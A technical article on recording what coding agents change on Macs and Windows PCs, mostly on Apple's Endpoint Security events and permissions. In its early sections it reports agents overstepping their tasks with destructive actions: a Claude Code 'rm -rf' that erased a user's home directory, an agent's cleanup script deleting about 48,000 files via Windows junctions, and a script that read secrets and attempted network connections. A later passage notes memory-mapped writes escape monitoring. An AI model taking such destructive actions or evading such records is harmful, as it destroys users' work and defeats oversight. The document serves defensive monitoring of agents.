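# Recording what coding agents change on Macs and Windows PCs: Endpoint Security, FSEvents, ETW and Sysmon

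## What a change record needs, and what differs on a developer's laptop

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, is a program that uses a language model to work on a software project. It reads files, edits them and runs commands until it has finished the task a person gave it. Many developers run coding agents on their own Mac or Windows PC, where the agent can usually change whatever its user can change. An agent session is one run of the agent from start to end, including every process it starts. A change record lists what one agent session created, altered, renamed or deleted, and the process responsible for each change.

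macOS and Windows come with services that can supply the raw material for such a record. The main ones are Endpoint Security and FSEvents from Apple, and Event Tracing for Windows (ETW) and Sysmon from Microsoft. Apple and Microsoft introduced all four before coding agents existed, for purposes such as security monitoring, backup and performance analysis. How well they serve this newer purpose is an open question for each of them.

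Coding agents are now ordinary tools. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of respondents who use AI coding assistants or agents use them daily, and the agents they name most are Claude Code (66%) and GitHub Copilot (59%). JetBrains (2026), a maker of programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers and found that 90% use coding agents at work at least weekly. The JetBrains figure includes both agents on the developer's own machine and agents in the cloud, and Stack Overflow's figures don't separate the two, so these figures don't measure how many developers run agents on their laptops.

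More direct evidence comes from people who monitor these machines. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, describes Claude Code and Cursor as "used all day on developer laptops", and Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon* lists laptops first among the places where agents run, ahead of automated build jobs and cloud environments. Windows users' reports of lost files show that they use coding agents too, although one developer, Domenic, insists on Linux and calls agentic coding practically impossible on Windows because the models' training leans so heavily on Unix tools.

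### Why the agent's transcript is not enough

Agents keep their own logs, which are the best source for finding out what the user asked and what the agent tried to do. According to the security company Nebulock, Claude Code, for example, writes one transcript file per session in a hidden folder in the user's home directory. Each entry includes the time, the session ID, the working folder and the text of the prompt or reply. When the agent uses a tool, the entry also includes the tool's name and its input, such as a file path or command.

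But the transcript shows the command, while the programs it starts make the changes. For example, `npm install` fetches the libraries that a JavaScript project depends on. The transcript contains the command and whatever it printed, perhaps the number of packages, but the command can create thousands of files on disk. Some packages also run installation scripts, which can write anywhere the user has permission to write.

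A deletion leaves even less behind. Willison (2025) reproduced a logged command, `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, from a session in which Claude Code erased most of a user's Mac. The final `~/` stands for the entire home directory. The log line shows what caused the loss but doesn't list the lost files, because `rm` normally prints nothing about what it deletes.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026), a paper about how people approve coding agents' actions, describes a case in which both a command and its effects were recorded. The logged command was `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, which sounds like a harmless dependency check. The trace showed the script reading `.env`, a file where developers often keep passwords and keys, and trying to open network connections. The user saw only 165 bytes of output. A change record would not include reads or connections, but a short command can hide writes in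 the same way.

The logged text may not match what ran. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a Codex user on OpenAI's forum reported that a command to delete one small temporary folder seemed to have deleted the whole workspace. The user guessed that the folder's name was lost as the command passed through two shells (programs that interpret typed commands) on its way to the deletion tool. Nobody has confirmed this, but a list of the actual deletions would be useful either way.

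### Processes, paths and handles

Any better record has to come from the operating system, and a few of its basic terms recur throughout.

The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the disk and other hardware. Every program has to go through it to open, write, rename or delete a file, so it is the natural place to observe changes.

A process is a running program. The process that starts another is its parent, and a process with all its descendants forms a process tree. To run `npm install`, the agent starts a shell, the shell starts npm, and npm may start further scripts and compilers. In Nebulock's examples, Claude Code starts the shell `bash`, which starts `sh`, which starts `node`, and on Windows, Cursor starts PowerShell. The agent's own process may therefore touch few of the files that change. In a case from July 2026 that Elastic examined, most of the activity came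 from shells and helper programs below Claude Code in the process tree.

The kernel gives each process a process ID, which is unique only while the process runs. macOS assigns IDs in increasing order up to just under 100,000, then starts again from free low numbers. Windows can reuse an ID soon after its process ends. An install command may start hundreds of short-lived processes, so a recorder that identifies processes by ID alone can attribute one program's changes to another. Recording each process's start time as well removes most of the ambiguity.

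A file path is the name a program uses to reach a file, such as `/Users/ana/shop/package.json`. Renaming a file changes its path without changing the file itself, and a link can give one file two paths.

A program gives the kernel a file's path when it opens the file, and the kernel returns a file handle, a number that stands for the file until the program closes it (macOS calls this a file descriptor). Later writes refer only to the handle. If a log entry for a write contains only a handle or some other internal identifier, the recorder needs the earlier entry for the opening to identify the file. That entry does not exist if recording started after the file was opened.

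### Six requirements

A change record for an agent session needs answers to the first five questions below. The sixth matters only if someone wants to undo the changes.

1. Which object changed?
2. How did it change: did a process create, alter, rename or delete it?
3. Which process did it?
4. Which agent session does that process belong to?
5. Is anything missing from the record?
6. What did the file hold before (its earlier content)?

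Links can make it hard to tell which object changed. A Windows junction, for example, is a folder entry that points to another folder. In September 2026, SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reported on an agent that was rebuilding a test environment. Its cleanup treated junctions as ordinary folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted those files. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, on the French site Developpez.com, gives the developer's count as 48,218 files and says the agent had written the cleanup script itself. A record of this session could contain only paths that appear to be inside the test environment, so to be useful it would have to resolve each path to the file's actual location.

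Replacement is the awkward case when recording how an object changed. Many programs save a file by writing the new version under a temporary name and then renaming it over the old one. This removes the old content without any process issuing a delete or writing to the old file, so a recorder that watches only for writes and deletions misses the change.

The need to record which process made a change is clearest when the agent may not be responsible. A contributor to *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, described a friend's Mac whose Documents folder emptied on September 22, 2026, the day the friend first used the Codex desktop app. The session log held no command that deleted or moved the folder's contents. The Trash had changed five seconds before the app started its first conversation, so the contributor suspected the app's own setup rather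 than anything the agent ran. This is a second-hand account, and the cause is unknown. The ID and program path of the process that emptied the folder would probably have settled the question in minutes, if recording had begun before the friend opened the app.

To link a file change to an agent session, the recorder has to follow the process tree back to the agent, so it must record process starts as well as file changes. Even a correct process ID and program name aren't enough, because `node` or `git` may be running for the agent, the developer or a second agent.

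When an event is lost, the record looks as if the change never happened. A recorder can detect the loss if the source numbers its events. Endpoint Security numbers each type of event separately, according to Apple's description as reprinted in Elastic's *macOS vs. Windows*. If the number for one type jumps from 41 to 44, two events of that type are missing. The recorder cannot tell which files they concerned, but it can mark the record as incomplete.

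Restoring a deleted file requires its earlier content, which a deletion notice does not contain. Some agents keep copies. Claude Code makes a checkpoint before each prompt, from which the user can restore files, but the documentation from its maker, Anthropic, lists large exceptions. Checkpoints cover edits that the agent makes with its own editing tools, but not files that shell commands modify. Anthropic warns that rewinding does not undo a change made with `sed -i`, a shell command that edits files in place, unless an editing tool had modified the same file earlier. Checkpoints usually also leave out the user's manual edits, edits from other sessions running at the same time, and most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main agent gives part of a task). The version-control system Git also keeps older versions, but only those that someone has committed, and in the junction case the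 cleanup wrecked the local Git history along with the files.

### Reports of operations and reports of changed places

A source of file events produces either operation reports or change reports. An operation report describes what a process did, for example that process 4121 created `config.tmp`, wrote to it, then renamed it to `config.json`. A change report identifies a file or folder that has changed, such as `config.json` or the folder that contains it.

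A program learns from a change report where to look. To find out what changed there, it has to compare the current state with a list or copy it made earlier, and that comparison cannot show which process was responsible. If the agent and the developer both save the same file within a second, the comparison shows a single difference. Change reports therefore suit backup programs, where it does not matter who made a change. For a change record, they can at best confirm that a file changed or point to a change that another source missed.

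Operation reports can answer the first three questions directly, but they are bulky. *Shall We Approve?* found that a typical agent action produces tens of kilobytes of raw trace, most of it about programs loading their libraries, checking language settings and rereading the same files. A trial run when the container starts captures the accesses that the shell and the tracer always make, and the paper's software subtracts these before picking out lasting file changes, network attempts and visible output. A change record needs only the lasting file changes and the process starts that link them to the agent. A recorder that requests only these from the system should avoid most of the volume from the outset, because so much of it consists of reads.

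### How a laptop differs from a server

On a Linux server, an administrator can use eBPF to load small tracing programs into the running kernel, and can run the agent in a container or under its own account. The agent then makes nearly all the changes inside that container. Few of these options are available on a developer's laptop.

On a laptop, the developer works alongside the agent under the same account, so the operating system records the agent's file changes under the same user name as those made by the developer's editor or a sync program. An event that includes the account but not the process is therefore almost useless for telling the agent's changes from the developer's.

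A developer may also run several agents at once. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, as saying that with AI "every individual becomes almost a manager of agents". Two Claude Code sessions in separate terminal windows run the same program with the same code signature, perhaps in the same project folder, so only their process trees distinguish them.

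A tool that developers install casually alongside their agent can hardly rely on custom kernel code on either Windows or macOS, which leaves the interfaces that Microsoft and Apple provide. Windows has long let outside companies write minifilter drivers, kernel code that can intervene before and after each file operation. Elastic praised the design in 2020 but warned that large companies spend millions of dollars supporting such drivers on customers' varied machines. Microsoft must also sign new kernel drivers. Apple goes further and discourages outside developers from running code in the kernel at all. A Mac with an Apple chip loads a third-party kernel extension only after someone lowers a startup security setting.

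Those interfaces have their own permission rules, which the developer may be unable to meet. On a company laptop, the IT department often keeps the administrator rights, so the developer can run an agent that rewrites an entire project but cannot turn on a system-wide record of what it did.

### The four built-in sources

Endpoint Security (ES) is Apple's programming interface for reporting file, process and other system events on macOS to approved programs, with details of the process that caused each event. A program subscribes through a connection called an ES client, which can also allow or deny some operations before they happen.

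FSEvents is the macOS service that reports which files or folders changed, but not which process changed them. It is the only one of the four that delivers change reports, and backup programs use it to find what to copy again.

Event Tracing for Windows (ETW) is the logging system that the Windows kernel and other programs use to publish events, including file operations and process starts. To receive them, a program starts a trace session, a recording with its own buffers, and chooses the providers (event sources) it wants, such as Microsoft-Windows-Kernel-File.

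Sysmon (System Monitor) is a Microsoft driver and service that write selected process, file and registry events to the Windows event log. The registry is the database where Windows and its programs keep their settings. An administrator uses a configuration file to choose which events Sysmon logs, so two PCs running it can hold very different records of the same agent session.

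## What Endpoint Security reports about files and processes

Apple introduced Endpoint Security (ES) in 2019 with macOS 10.15. It is a C interface for security software, which previously needed its own kernel code or an ageing audit log. From a single ES message, a recorder can identify which object changed, how it changed and which process changed it. File contents are harder to record because ES reports operations on files, not the data inside them.

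### From a system call to the recorder

A program asks the kernel to do something by making a system call, such as `rename`, or `unlink` to delete a file. Suppose the agent runs a script that renames `config.tmp` to `config.json`. According to Apple's *Build an Endpoint Security app* (2020), a talk for developers, the event then takes this route:

1. The script's process makes the `rename` call.
2. A hook in the kernel, which is code that runs whenever a process makes this call, passes the operation to Endpoint Security.
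3. If any client has subscribed to rename events, ES collects details of the process and the file and puts them into a message.
4. ES adds the message to the queue of every subscribed client at the same time. For a NOTIFY event, the kernel then carries on with the rename without waiting for an answer.
5. Each client's handler, a function that the recorder's developer wrote, receives the message. The handler gets one message at a time, and the next arrives only when it has finished with the last.

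ES events are good evidence because of the hooks. Kevin Elliott, an engineer in Apple's developer support group, explained to a developer in *FSEvents vs Endpoint Security Framework for a macOS file-operation audit product* (July 2026) that the hooks cover most or all of the critical system calls, so a process can't make a call to open, write or clone a file without ES registering it.

A recorder creates a client with `es_new_client` and gives `es_subscribe` a list of event types, as the sample code in Apple's *Client* shows. Creating a client requires permission from both Apple and the user, as the next section explains. An ordinary client receives the chosen events from every process on the Mac, not just the agent. It receives no other types of event, so a recorder that leaves out truncation, for example, will never report that a process emptied a file.

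A client can also mute events it doesn't want, either from a particular process or from all processes that run a particular program. Apple's *What's new in Endpoint Security* (2022) describes how clients can also mute events by the path of the affected file, or invert muting to receive only the events that match. Muting can leave gaps in a change record. A recorder that mutes `node_modules`, where npm puts downloaded libraries, avoids a large number of messages during an install, but it also misses every change an installation script makes there. macOS itself mutes some event types for a few programs by default. A client can unmute them, but Apple advises against it because the muting prevents system hangs.

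### NOTIFY and AUTH events

Many event types exist in two forms. `ES_EVENT_TYPE_NOTIFY_RENAME` reports a rename, while `ES_EVENT_TYPE_AUTH_RENAME` makes the kernel hold the rename until the client allows or denies it. Antivirus programs need AUTH events to block operations. A recorder normally has nothing to block, so it should subscribe only to NOTIFY events.

macOS waits for an AUTH client to allow or deny an operation, so a fault in the client can stall the whole machine. Elliott says mistakes or delays in handling AUTH messages can be "absolutely catastrophic". Each message has a deadline for the reply. Patrick Wardle, who writes free Mac security tools, found a 15-second deadline for one event type (*Building a Firewall ...via Endpoint Security!?*, 2026), but Apple warns that deadlines vary between messages. By default, macOS kills a client that misses a deadline and lets the operation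 go ahead. Developers on the forum for Apple's *Endpoint Security* describe a newer setting that keeps the client running and either allows or denies the operation. If a NOTIFY client hangs, the record loses events, but the developer's Mac keeps working.

AUTH events would also make a worse record. ES caches clients' answers and sends no AUTH event when the cache already holds an answer for the operation, so a program could open the same file 50 times and produce one AUTH event. An AUTH message also arrives before the operation is allowed or denied. A NOTIFY message includes that decision, and a recorder has to check it because another ES client, such as a company's security product, may have denied the operation.

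The kernel doesn't wait for the recorder to handle a NOTIFY event, so by the time the recorder learns of a deletion, the file may be gone. A recorder that wants to save earlier content could use AUTH events to hold a deletion, truncation or replacement while it copies the file. Edits are harder to handle because there is no AUTH event for writing to a file. There is none for closing a file either, as Apple's support engineer Quinn confirmed in *Missing synchronous events for close in Endpoint Security Framework*. The recorder would have to copy the file whenever a process opens it for writing, even if the process then changes nothing.

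That would make file opens across the Mac wait for the recorder, unless it muted the other processes. Elliott guesses that normal use produces between 100 and 1,000 open calls a second. For most developers, Git and backups are a safer source of earlier content than a home-made AUTH client.

### What every message contains

Endpoint Security delivers every event in a message with the same basic structure, which Apple documents in *es_message_t*. Each message contains the time, the event type, a description of the process that acted, and data specific to the event. Apple has added fields over the years, so the message also includes a version number, which a recorder must check before reading a newer field.

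The time comes in two forms. One is an ordinary date and time, such as `2024-02-15T23:25:48.767740512Z`, an example from Jamf, which sells Mac management software. The other, `mach_time`, is an internal counter that doesn't jump when the Mac corrects its clock, so it works well for comparing events on the same machine.

The description of the process includes an audit token, the kernel's identifier for one process instance. The token contains the process ID, a version number, and user and group IDs. If macOS reuses a process ID, the new process has a different version number, so a recorder that stores the whole token can tell the two processes apart.

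The message also identifies the parent process and the responsible process, which is the app to which macOS attributes a privacy permission. The responsible process is often the terminal app in which the developer started the agent, so it doesn't help distinguish two agents that run in the same terminal app.

The signing fields show which program was running. They include an identifier such as `com.apple.touch`, the developer's team ID if there is one, and a hash of the signed code. According to Apple's *es_process_t*, they reflect the process's state when ES generated the message, so the recorder doesn't have to look up a process that may already have ended. For an interpreter such as `node` or `python3`, though, the signature identifies the interpreter but not the script it runs.

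File events include the file's path and metadata such as its inode number, which identifies the file within a disk volume regardless of its name. A flag shows whether ES truncated a very long path. Objective-See, a non-profit that publishes Mac security tools, demonstrated the file events in 2019 with an `echo` command that wrote a line to `/tmp/test`. The events gave the path as `/private/tmp/test` because ES had followed the Mac's link from `/tmp` to `/private/tmp`. Resolved paths like this are useful for identifying the files an agent changed when its command used a misleading path.

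### Fork, exec and exit

On macOS, as on other Unix systems, starting a program takes two steps. A process first calls fork to create a copy of itself with a new process ID. The copy then calls exec to replace the program it is running with another one, and keeps the same ID. When a process ends, ES reports an exit event that includes the process's exit status.

Apple demonstrated the sequence with `ps`, a command that lists processes. The shell forked, the new process executed `/bin/ps`, and an exit event followed with status 0. With an invalid option, the status was 256, which is how the system encodes exit code 1. A recorder needs fork events to build the process tree and exec events to identify the program each process runs. Exit events show when a process has finished, which helps the recorder detect background processes that are still running after the agent exits.

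The exec event is the most informative of the three. When a developer's agent runs `npm install`, the shell starts `npm`, a script whose first line runs it through `/usr/bin/env`, which finds `node` and executes it. This abridged message describes `env` executing `node`. The values are invented, and the layout follows `eslogger`, Apple's command-line tool for printing ES events.

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T10:14:02.118402377Z",
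  "process": {
    "audit_token": { "pid": 4121, "pidversion": 90213, "euid": 501 },
    "executable": { "path": "/usr/bin/env" }
  },
  "event": {
    "exec": {
      "target": {
        "audit_token": { "pid": 4121, "pidversion": 90214, "euid": 501 },
        "parent_audit_token": { "pid": 4118, "pidversion": 90207 },
        "responsible_audit_token": { "pid": 812, "pidversion": 2466 },
        "signing_id": "node",
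        "team_id": "ABCDE12345",
        "executable": { "path": "/usr/local/bin/node" }
      },
      "args": ["node", "/usr/local/bin/npm", "install"],
      "cwd": { "path": "/Users/ana/shop" }
    }
  }
}
```

The `process` part describes the process before the exec, and `target` describes it afterwards. The process ID is 4121 in both, but the version number is one higher in `target` because the kernel issues a new version number at each exec. A recorder that uses audit tokens as keys must link the two tokens, or it will treat `env` and `node` as unrelated processes. The arguments show that this copy of `node` is running npm, which the signature doesn't show. The working folder, `cwd`, shows which project it is running in.

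Arguments can contain passwords and access keys. Exec events also expose environment variables, where developers often store more of these secrets. A change record doesn't need the full arguments or environment variables, so a recorder should remove secrets from the arguments and discard the environment variables before saving anything.

### The file events

Apple's *es_event_type_t* lists dozens of NOTIFY events, many of which concern reading. The table shows the ones that matter most for a change record. It omits the prefix `ES_EVENT_TYPE_NOTIFY_` from each name.

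| Event | What the process did | Details in the message |
|---|---|---|
| `CREATE` | Created a file or folder | Its path |
| `OPEN` | Opened a file | Its path, and whether for reading or writing |
| `WRITE` | Wrote to a file | Its path |
| `CLOSE` | Closed a file | Its path and a `modified` flag |
| `TRUNCATE` | Set a file's length, often to zero | Its path, but not the new length |
| `RENAME` | Changed a file's name or folder | The old and new paths, and any file it replaced |
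| `UNLINK` | Deleted a file's name | Its path and parent folder |
| `LINK` | Gave a file a second name (a hard link) | The file, and the new name and folder |
| `CLONE` | Cloned a file | The source, and the new name and folder |
| `COPYFILE` | Copied a file with one particular system call | The source and the copy |
| `EXCHANGEDATA` | Swapped the contents of two files | Both files |
| `SETMODE`, `SETOWNER` | Changed a file's permissions or owner | Its path and the new value |
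| `SETEXTATTR`, `DELETEEXTATTR` | Set or removed an extended attribute | Its path and the attribute's name, but not its value |

Extended attributes are small pieces of data attached to a file. macOS uses one called `com.apple.quarantine` to mark downloads that it should check before they first run. An agent may remove this attribute to get a downloaded tool working, which changes the Mac's defences without altering the tool. Endpoint Security reports the removal as a `DELETEEXTATTR` event. Making a script executable with `chmod +x` produces a `SETMODE` event. A thorough recorder would also subscribe to the events for access control lists, file flags and timestamps.

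ES improves most on the agent's transcript when files are deleted. `rm -rf` deletes items one at a time, so a command like the one in Willison's example would produce a long series of `UNLINK` events, each with a path. But moving a file to the Trash is normally a rename, because the Trash is a folder.

A recorder can detect edits from either `WRITE` or `CLOSE` events. A program that saves a large file in pieces may produce hundreds of write events. The close event comes once the program has finished with the file, and its `modified` flag, documented in Apple's *es_event_close_t*, distinguishes edits from reads. A recorder that relies on `CLOSE` alone has far fewer messages to handle, but it can't report edits while a file stays open, as when a development server keeps its log open for hours. `CLOSE` is also weaker evidence of which process made the edit, because a process can inherit an open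 file from its parent and close it without having written to it.

Recording both and merging repeated writes by the same process to the same file solves most of this. In Objective-See's `echo` test, the open, write and close events all came from `/bin/zsh`. No separate `echo` process appeared because `echo` is built into the shell. When an agent makes small edits with shell commands, Endpoint Security will often report the shell itself as the writer.

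A rename is the most useful file event. In this second abridged message, again with invented values, the `node` process from the exec message replaces the project's `package.json`.

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T10:14:07.482913604Z",
  "process": {
    "audit_token": { "pid": 4121, "pidversion": 90214, "euid": 501 },
    "executable": { "path": "/usr/local/bin/node" }
  },
  "event": {
    "rename": {
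      "source": {
        "path": "/Users/ana/shop/package.json.tmp",
        "stat": { "st_ino": 7310552 }
      },
      "destination": {
        "existing_file": {
          "path": "/Users/ana/shop/package.json",
          "stat": { "st_ino": 7298816 }
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The process ID and version number match those in the `target` of the exec message, so the recorder can attribute the rename to `npm install`. The `existing_file` field shows that the rename replaced a file. If nothing had existed under the new name, the message would have contained `new_path` instead, with a folder and a filename. The two inode numbers differ, so the file now called `package.json` is a different file from the one it replaced.

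### What a write event leaves out

Objective-See printed the structure for a write event from Apple's 2019 developer kit. Apart from reserved space, its only field identified the file, so it didn't include the bytes written, their number or their position. A recorder can use the event to report that process 4121 wrote to `server.js`, but not whether the process fixed a typo or deleted half the code.

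The write event also omits the file's new size. In autumn 2026 a developer wrote on Apple's forum that a customer wanted the size before and after every write. The event included file metadata, but the developer found that it dated from before the write.

After a file closes, a recorder can read it, note its size and compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents. Apple warns that a message is only a snapshot and that the system keeps running while the client reads it, so another process may change the file before the recorder reads it. The developer's editor and the agent may well be working on the same file, and a hash taken half a second late could belong to the developer's version. The recorder should therefore store the time of the hash and not present the hash as part of the event.

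### Changes through memory

A process can change a file without making a write call by asking the kernel to map the file into its memory and then changing that memory. The kernel copies the changes to disk later. The process makes each change without a system call, so no hook runs and Endpoint Security reports no write event.

Elliott says that once a process has opened and mapped a file, an ES client loses any control over what happens to the file. The process can even pass its access to the mapped memory to another process, after which there is "no way to really track what happens". Quinn had earlier agreed with a developer named Moshe, in *No Endpoint Security events for read/write from/to shared memory*, that there are also no events indicating reads and writes in the related case of memory that programs share without a file on disk.

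ES does report the mapping itself. According to Apple's *es_event_mmap_t*, the `MMAP` event identifies the file and the starting position. Docs.rs' *endpoint-sec 0.6.0*, the documentation for a Rust library that uses ES, adds that the event includes the mapping's permissions and type. A recorder can use these to pick out mappings that are both writable and shared, which are the ones that can change the file. Changes made through a private mapping go to the process's own copy instead.

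The close event's `modified` flag covers only changes made through system calls. Since macOS 13, the event also has a `was_mapped_writable` field, which is true if any process mapped the file as writable at some point in the lifetime of its vnode, the kernel's in-memory object for a file. That lifetime can be long. In a test that a developer posted on Apple's forum, the value turned true after a shared mapping and stayed true on later closes, even when the program had opened the file only to read it. It went back to false only when the developer deleted and recreated the file.

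The behaviour fits the definition in Docs.rs, although the developer suspected a bug. The test program had opened the file for reading and writing but requested only read access to the shared mapping, so even the first "true" didn't mean that anything had changed. The field is useful as a hint to compare the file's hash with an earlier one, but a recorder that lists every file marked "true" as altered would include false entries.

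How much the gap matters depends on the programs the agent runs. Most source-code edits go through ordinary write calls, but databases are more likely to use mappings. SQLite, which many apps embed, maps a temporary index file into memory in one of its common modes but normally writes the database itself through system calls. A recorder that ignored mappings would lose little with SQLite. But a deliberately evasive program could use a mapping to change any file it can open for writing. FSEvents can serve as a cross-check because it reports changes on disk however they were made, although it can't identify the process responsible.

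### Copies, moves and saves

Some operations that seem basic to a user, such as copying a file, don't exist for the file system, so a recorder has to infer them. Elliott calls file copying "a commonly agreed-upon user hallucination". Apart from rare cases such as hard links, a new file appears when a process either creates it and writes to it or clones an existing file. Cloning is possible only on APFS, the standard file system on current Macs. A clone shares its storage with the original until one of them changes.

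The `CLONE` event identifies both files, so the recorder can report a clone as a fact. Package managers also use cloning. For example, pnpm tries to clone libraries from a central store into the project, and a recorder without the `CLONE` event could miss them. When a program instead reads one file and writes its contents to another, ES reports an open, a creation and some writes, but nothing that links the two files. The recorder can compare hashes and conclude that the second file is a copy, but this is a guess about what the program did. The `COPYFILE` event doesn't solve the problem, because it covers only one system call and programs can copy files in many other ways.

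The developer in the exchange with Elliott decided to keep the raw events and store conclusions such as "copy" in a separate, clearly labelled layer. A recorder for coding agents can do the same. Its task is easier than that of an audit product that follows media files from place to place, because it only needs to record that the agent created `backup.js`. Whether `backup.js` began as a copy of `server.js` is useful but not essential information.

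Within one disk volume, a move is a rename that puts the file in a different folder, so the recorder can compare the old and new folders and label the change a move or a rename. A rename can't cross volumes, so a program has to copy the file and delete the original, and the record will show a creation in one place and a deletion in another.

A naive recorder most often goes wrong when a program saves a file. In *Endpoint security*, another thread on Apple's forum, a developer tried to protect a file by denying attempts to open it for writing. This stopped `echo`, but the text editors vim and TextEdit still saved their changes. Quinn replied that the most common cause is a safe save, in which the program writes to a temporary file and then renames it. The program never opens the original for writing, so the developer's filter didn't block the save.

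A recorder should log a safe save as "altered `package.json`", although the underlying events are the creation of one file and the replacement of another. It can detect a safe save by looking for a process that writes a new file and soon renames it over an existing one in the same folder. It should also keep the original events, because an agent that deliberately replaces one file with a different one produces the same pattern.

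Apple's recommended method makes this harder. Elliott explains that it uses a variant of the rename call, `RENAME_SWAP`, which exchanges the contents of two files in one step and leaves their core metadata intact. The old version then stays under the temporary name until the program deletes it. The rename structure that Objective-See printed in 2019 has a source and a destination but no field that marks an exchange. If the record shows a file moving from a temporary name to `package.json`, followed by the deletion of a file with that same temporary name, a swap is a likely explanation. In a swap, the deletion removes the old contents, so a recorder that hides temporary files to keep its list short may also hide that loss.

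The older `EXCHANGEDATA` event also reports when two files swap contents, but APFS doesn't support the system call that triggers it. On a current Mac, the event should appear only for external disks with an older format, if at all.

### Newer event types

The file and process events have changed little since 2020, and most of the recent additions concern security. macOS 13 added events for logins, for malware that Apple's built-in scanner finds, and for programs that register to start automatically. macOS 15 added an event for when a user overrides a warning about an untrusted app, and macOS 15.4 added one for changes to privacy permissions. The automatic-start event is the most useful of these for a change record, because a background service that an agent installs keeps running after the agent's session ends.

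Elliott tells developers to treat the comments in Apple's header files, the part of the developer kit that defines the interface, as the authoritative documentation. The events up to macOS 15.4 have names and comments there. The headers for macOS 26.4 add seven more, `ES_EVENT_TYPE_RESERVED_0` to `ES_EVENT_TYPE_RESERVED_6`, with no explanation.

Wardle tried to subscribe to all seven, but only the last four subscriptions worked. Wardle printed the raw bytes of the messages, used Claude to help interpret them, and concluded that events 5 and 6 are the AUTH and NOTIFY forms of an outgoing network connection. When Wardle ran `curl google.com`, the messages contained the process, the host name and the IP address. Phorion's *Reverse Engineering macOS 26.4's Undocumented Socket Bind Events* identified events 3 and 4 as socket binds, which occur when a program claims a network address or port.

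Apple said in 2020 that it had deliberately left most network activity out of ES because another framework covers it. Wardle got the connection event working in LuLu, a free firewall, but did not release that version because Apple could change an undocumented event at any time. Recording changes doesn't require network connections, so a recorder can ignore these events until Apple documents them.

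## Permission to use Endpoint Security, and the macOS 27 client for a program's own descendants

An ordinary Endpoint Security client can monitor what every program and user does on a Mac, so Apple requires it to have an Apple-issued entitlement, root privileges and Full Disk Access. macOS 27 adds a narrower client that monitors only the process that creates it and that process's descendants. This client needs the entitlement but not root privileges or Full Disk Access.

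### What a system-wide client needs

An entitlement is a permission written into a program's code signature. Developers can add many entitlements themselves, but Apple restricts some, including the one for Endpoint Security, `com.apple.developer.endpoint-security.client`. To use a restricted entitlement, a program must contain a provisioning profile, a file in which Apple authorizes the developer to use the entitlement in that program. A bare command-line program has nowhere to keep the profile, so developers usually put even a background program inside an app bundle, the folder structure of a normal Mac app.

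Root is the Unix administrator account, which can act on any user's files. A developer with administrator rights can start a program as root with the `sudo` command, and macOS can start background services as root.

Full Disk Access is one of the privacy permissions that macOS manages through Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC). Without this permission, even a root process can't read a user's mail or messages. According to Apple's *es_new_client(_:_:)*, the user approves an ES client by adding the app to the Full Disk Access list in the privacy settings.

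If one of the three is missing, `es_new_client` fails and returns a code that identifies the problem.

| What is missing | Error code |
|---|---|
| The entitlement | `ES_NEW_CLIENT_RESULT_ERR_NOT_ENTITLED` |
| Full Disk Access | `ES_NEW_CLIENT_RESULT_ERR_NOT_PERMITTED` |
| Root | `ES_NEW_CLIENT_RESULT_ERR_NOT_PRIVILEGED` |

The function returns only one code at a time, so fixing one problem may reveal the next. Developers can get the root error in automated tests. One developer on Apple's forum got it when running an ES client under XCTest, Apple's testing tool, because the tests didn't run as root.

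The table doesn't cover every failure. If a program is signed with the entitlement but has no valid profile to authorize it, macOS kills the program at launch, before it can call `es_new_client` and get a code. The App Sandbox, which confines an app to a limited set of files and services, can also block the connection. When another developer on Apple's forum combined an ES client and a network filter in one program, `es_new_client` returned the general code `ES_NEW_CLIENT_RESULT_ERR_INTERNAL`, and a possible sandbox violation appeared only in the system log.

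### Approval for development and for distribution

Apple approves the entitlement separately for development and for distribution. Development approval lets a developer build and test an ES client on Macs registered to their own developer account. Distribution approval lets them sign a version that runs on other people's Macs. A recorder that only its author uses could work with development approval alone, but a tool for other developers needs both.

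Some developers have waited months for permission. In December 2026, the maker of AI Device Guard, a planned security app against unauthorised actions by AI agents, complained on Apple's forum about a request submitted on September 30. After 62 days, Apple had assigned the development entitlement, but the distribution request was still marked "Submitted". The developer had contacted Apple's support several times without getting a substantive answer.

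According to a developer's post on Apple's forum, Apple refused in 2024 to approve distribution of the developer's data-loss prevention software, which stops staff from leaking company files. Development approval had taken three months, and the refusal came after three more. The only specific reason Apple gave was "Rejecting duplicate request", so it may have rejected the paperwork without judging the product. The developer needed distribution approval even though the software was meant only for use inside a company.

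These individual complaints don't show how long a typical request takes, because developers who get a quick answer have little reason to post about it. A team that plans to build an ES recorder should still allow several months.

The entitlement also complicates open-source recorders, because a copy that a user compiles doesn't carry the project's signature or profile. Users have to run the project's signed version or get approval themselves, and any change to the program requires signing it again.

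### A launch daemon is enough

Kevin Elliott, the Apple support engineer, wrote in *Is there some tutorial for the new es_new_descendants_client function?*, a thread on Apple's forum, that the entitlement "isn't restricted to system extensions and never has been", though developers often believe it is. A system extension is a background program that an app installs and macOS manages. Most ES clients are instead launch daemons.

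A launch daemon is a background program that `launchd`, the macOS process that starts and supervises services, runs outside any user's login session. An administrator has to install it once, but it normally runs as root, so it meets the root requirement without anyone typing `sudo` each time.

System extensions exist mainly so that a security product can start before any other third-party software. An agent recorder gains little from this because nobody starts a coding agent that early. The user must also approve a system extension separately. macOS 15 moved this approval to a list under Login Items & Extensions in System Settings. A launch daemon doesn't need this approval, but it still needs Full Disk Access.

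### Granting Full Disk Access

How a recorder gets Full Disk Access depends on whether a company manages the Mac. On an unmanaged Mac, a person has to grant it in System Settings. The installer can open the right page and show instructions, but it can't turn on the permission. Forcepoint, which sells data-loss prevention software, lists four components that need Full Disk Access on a Mac, including its ES daemon.

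Companies usually manage their Macs through mobile device management (MDM), software that configures many computers remotely. Huntress' *Ask the Mac Guy* explains how an administrator can use MDM to send each Mac a Privacy Preferences Policy Control (PPPC) payload, a group of settings that grants permissions to named programs. The payload for Huntress' own security product identifies the program as `com.huntresslabs.www` and gives it Full Disk Access, so the user doesn't have to click anything. macOS accepts this payload only from an MDM server, so an installer can't add it.

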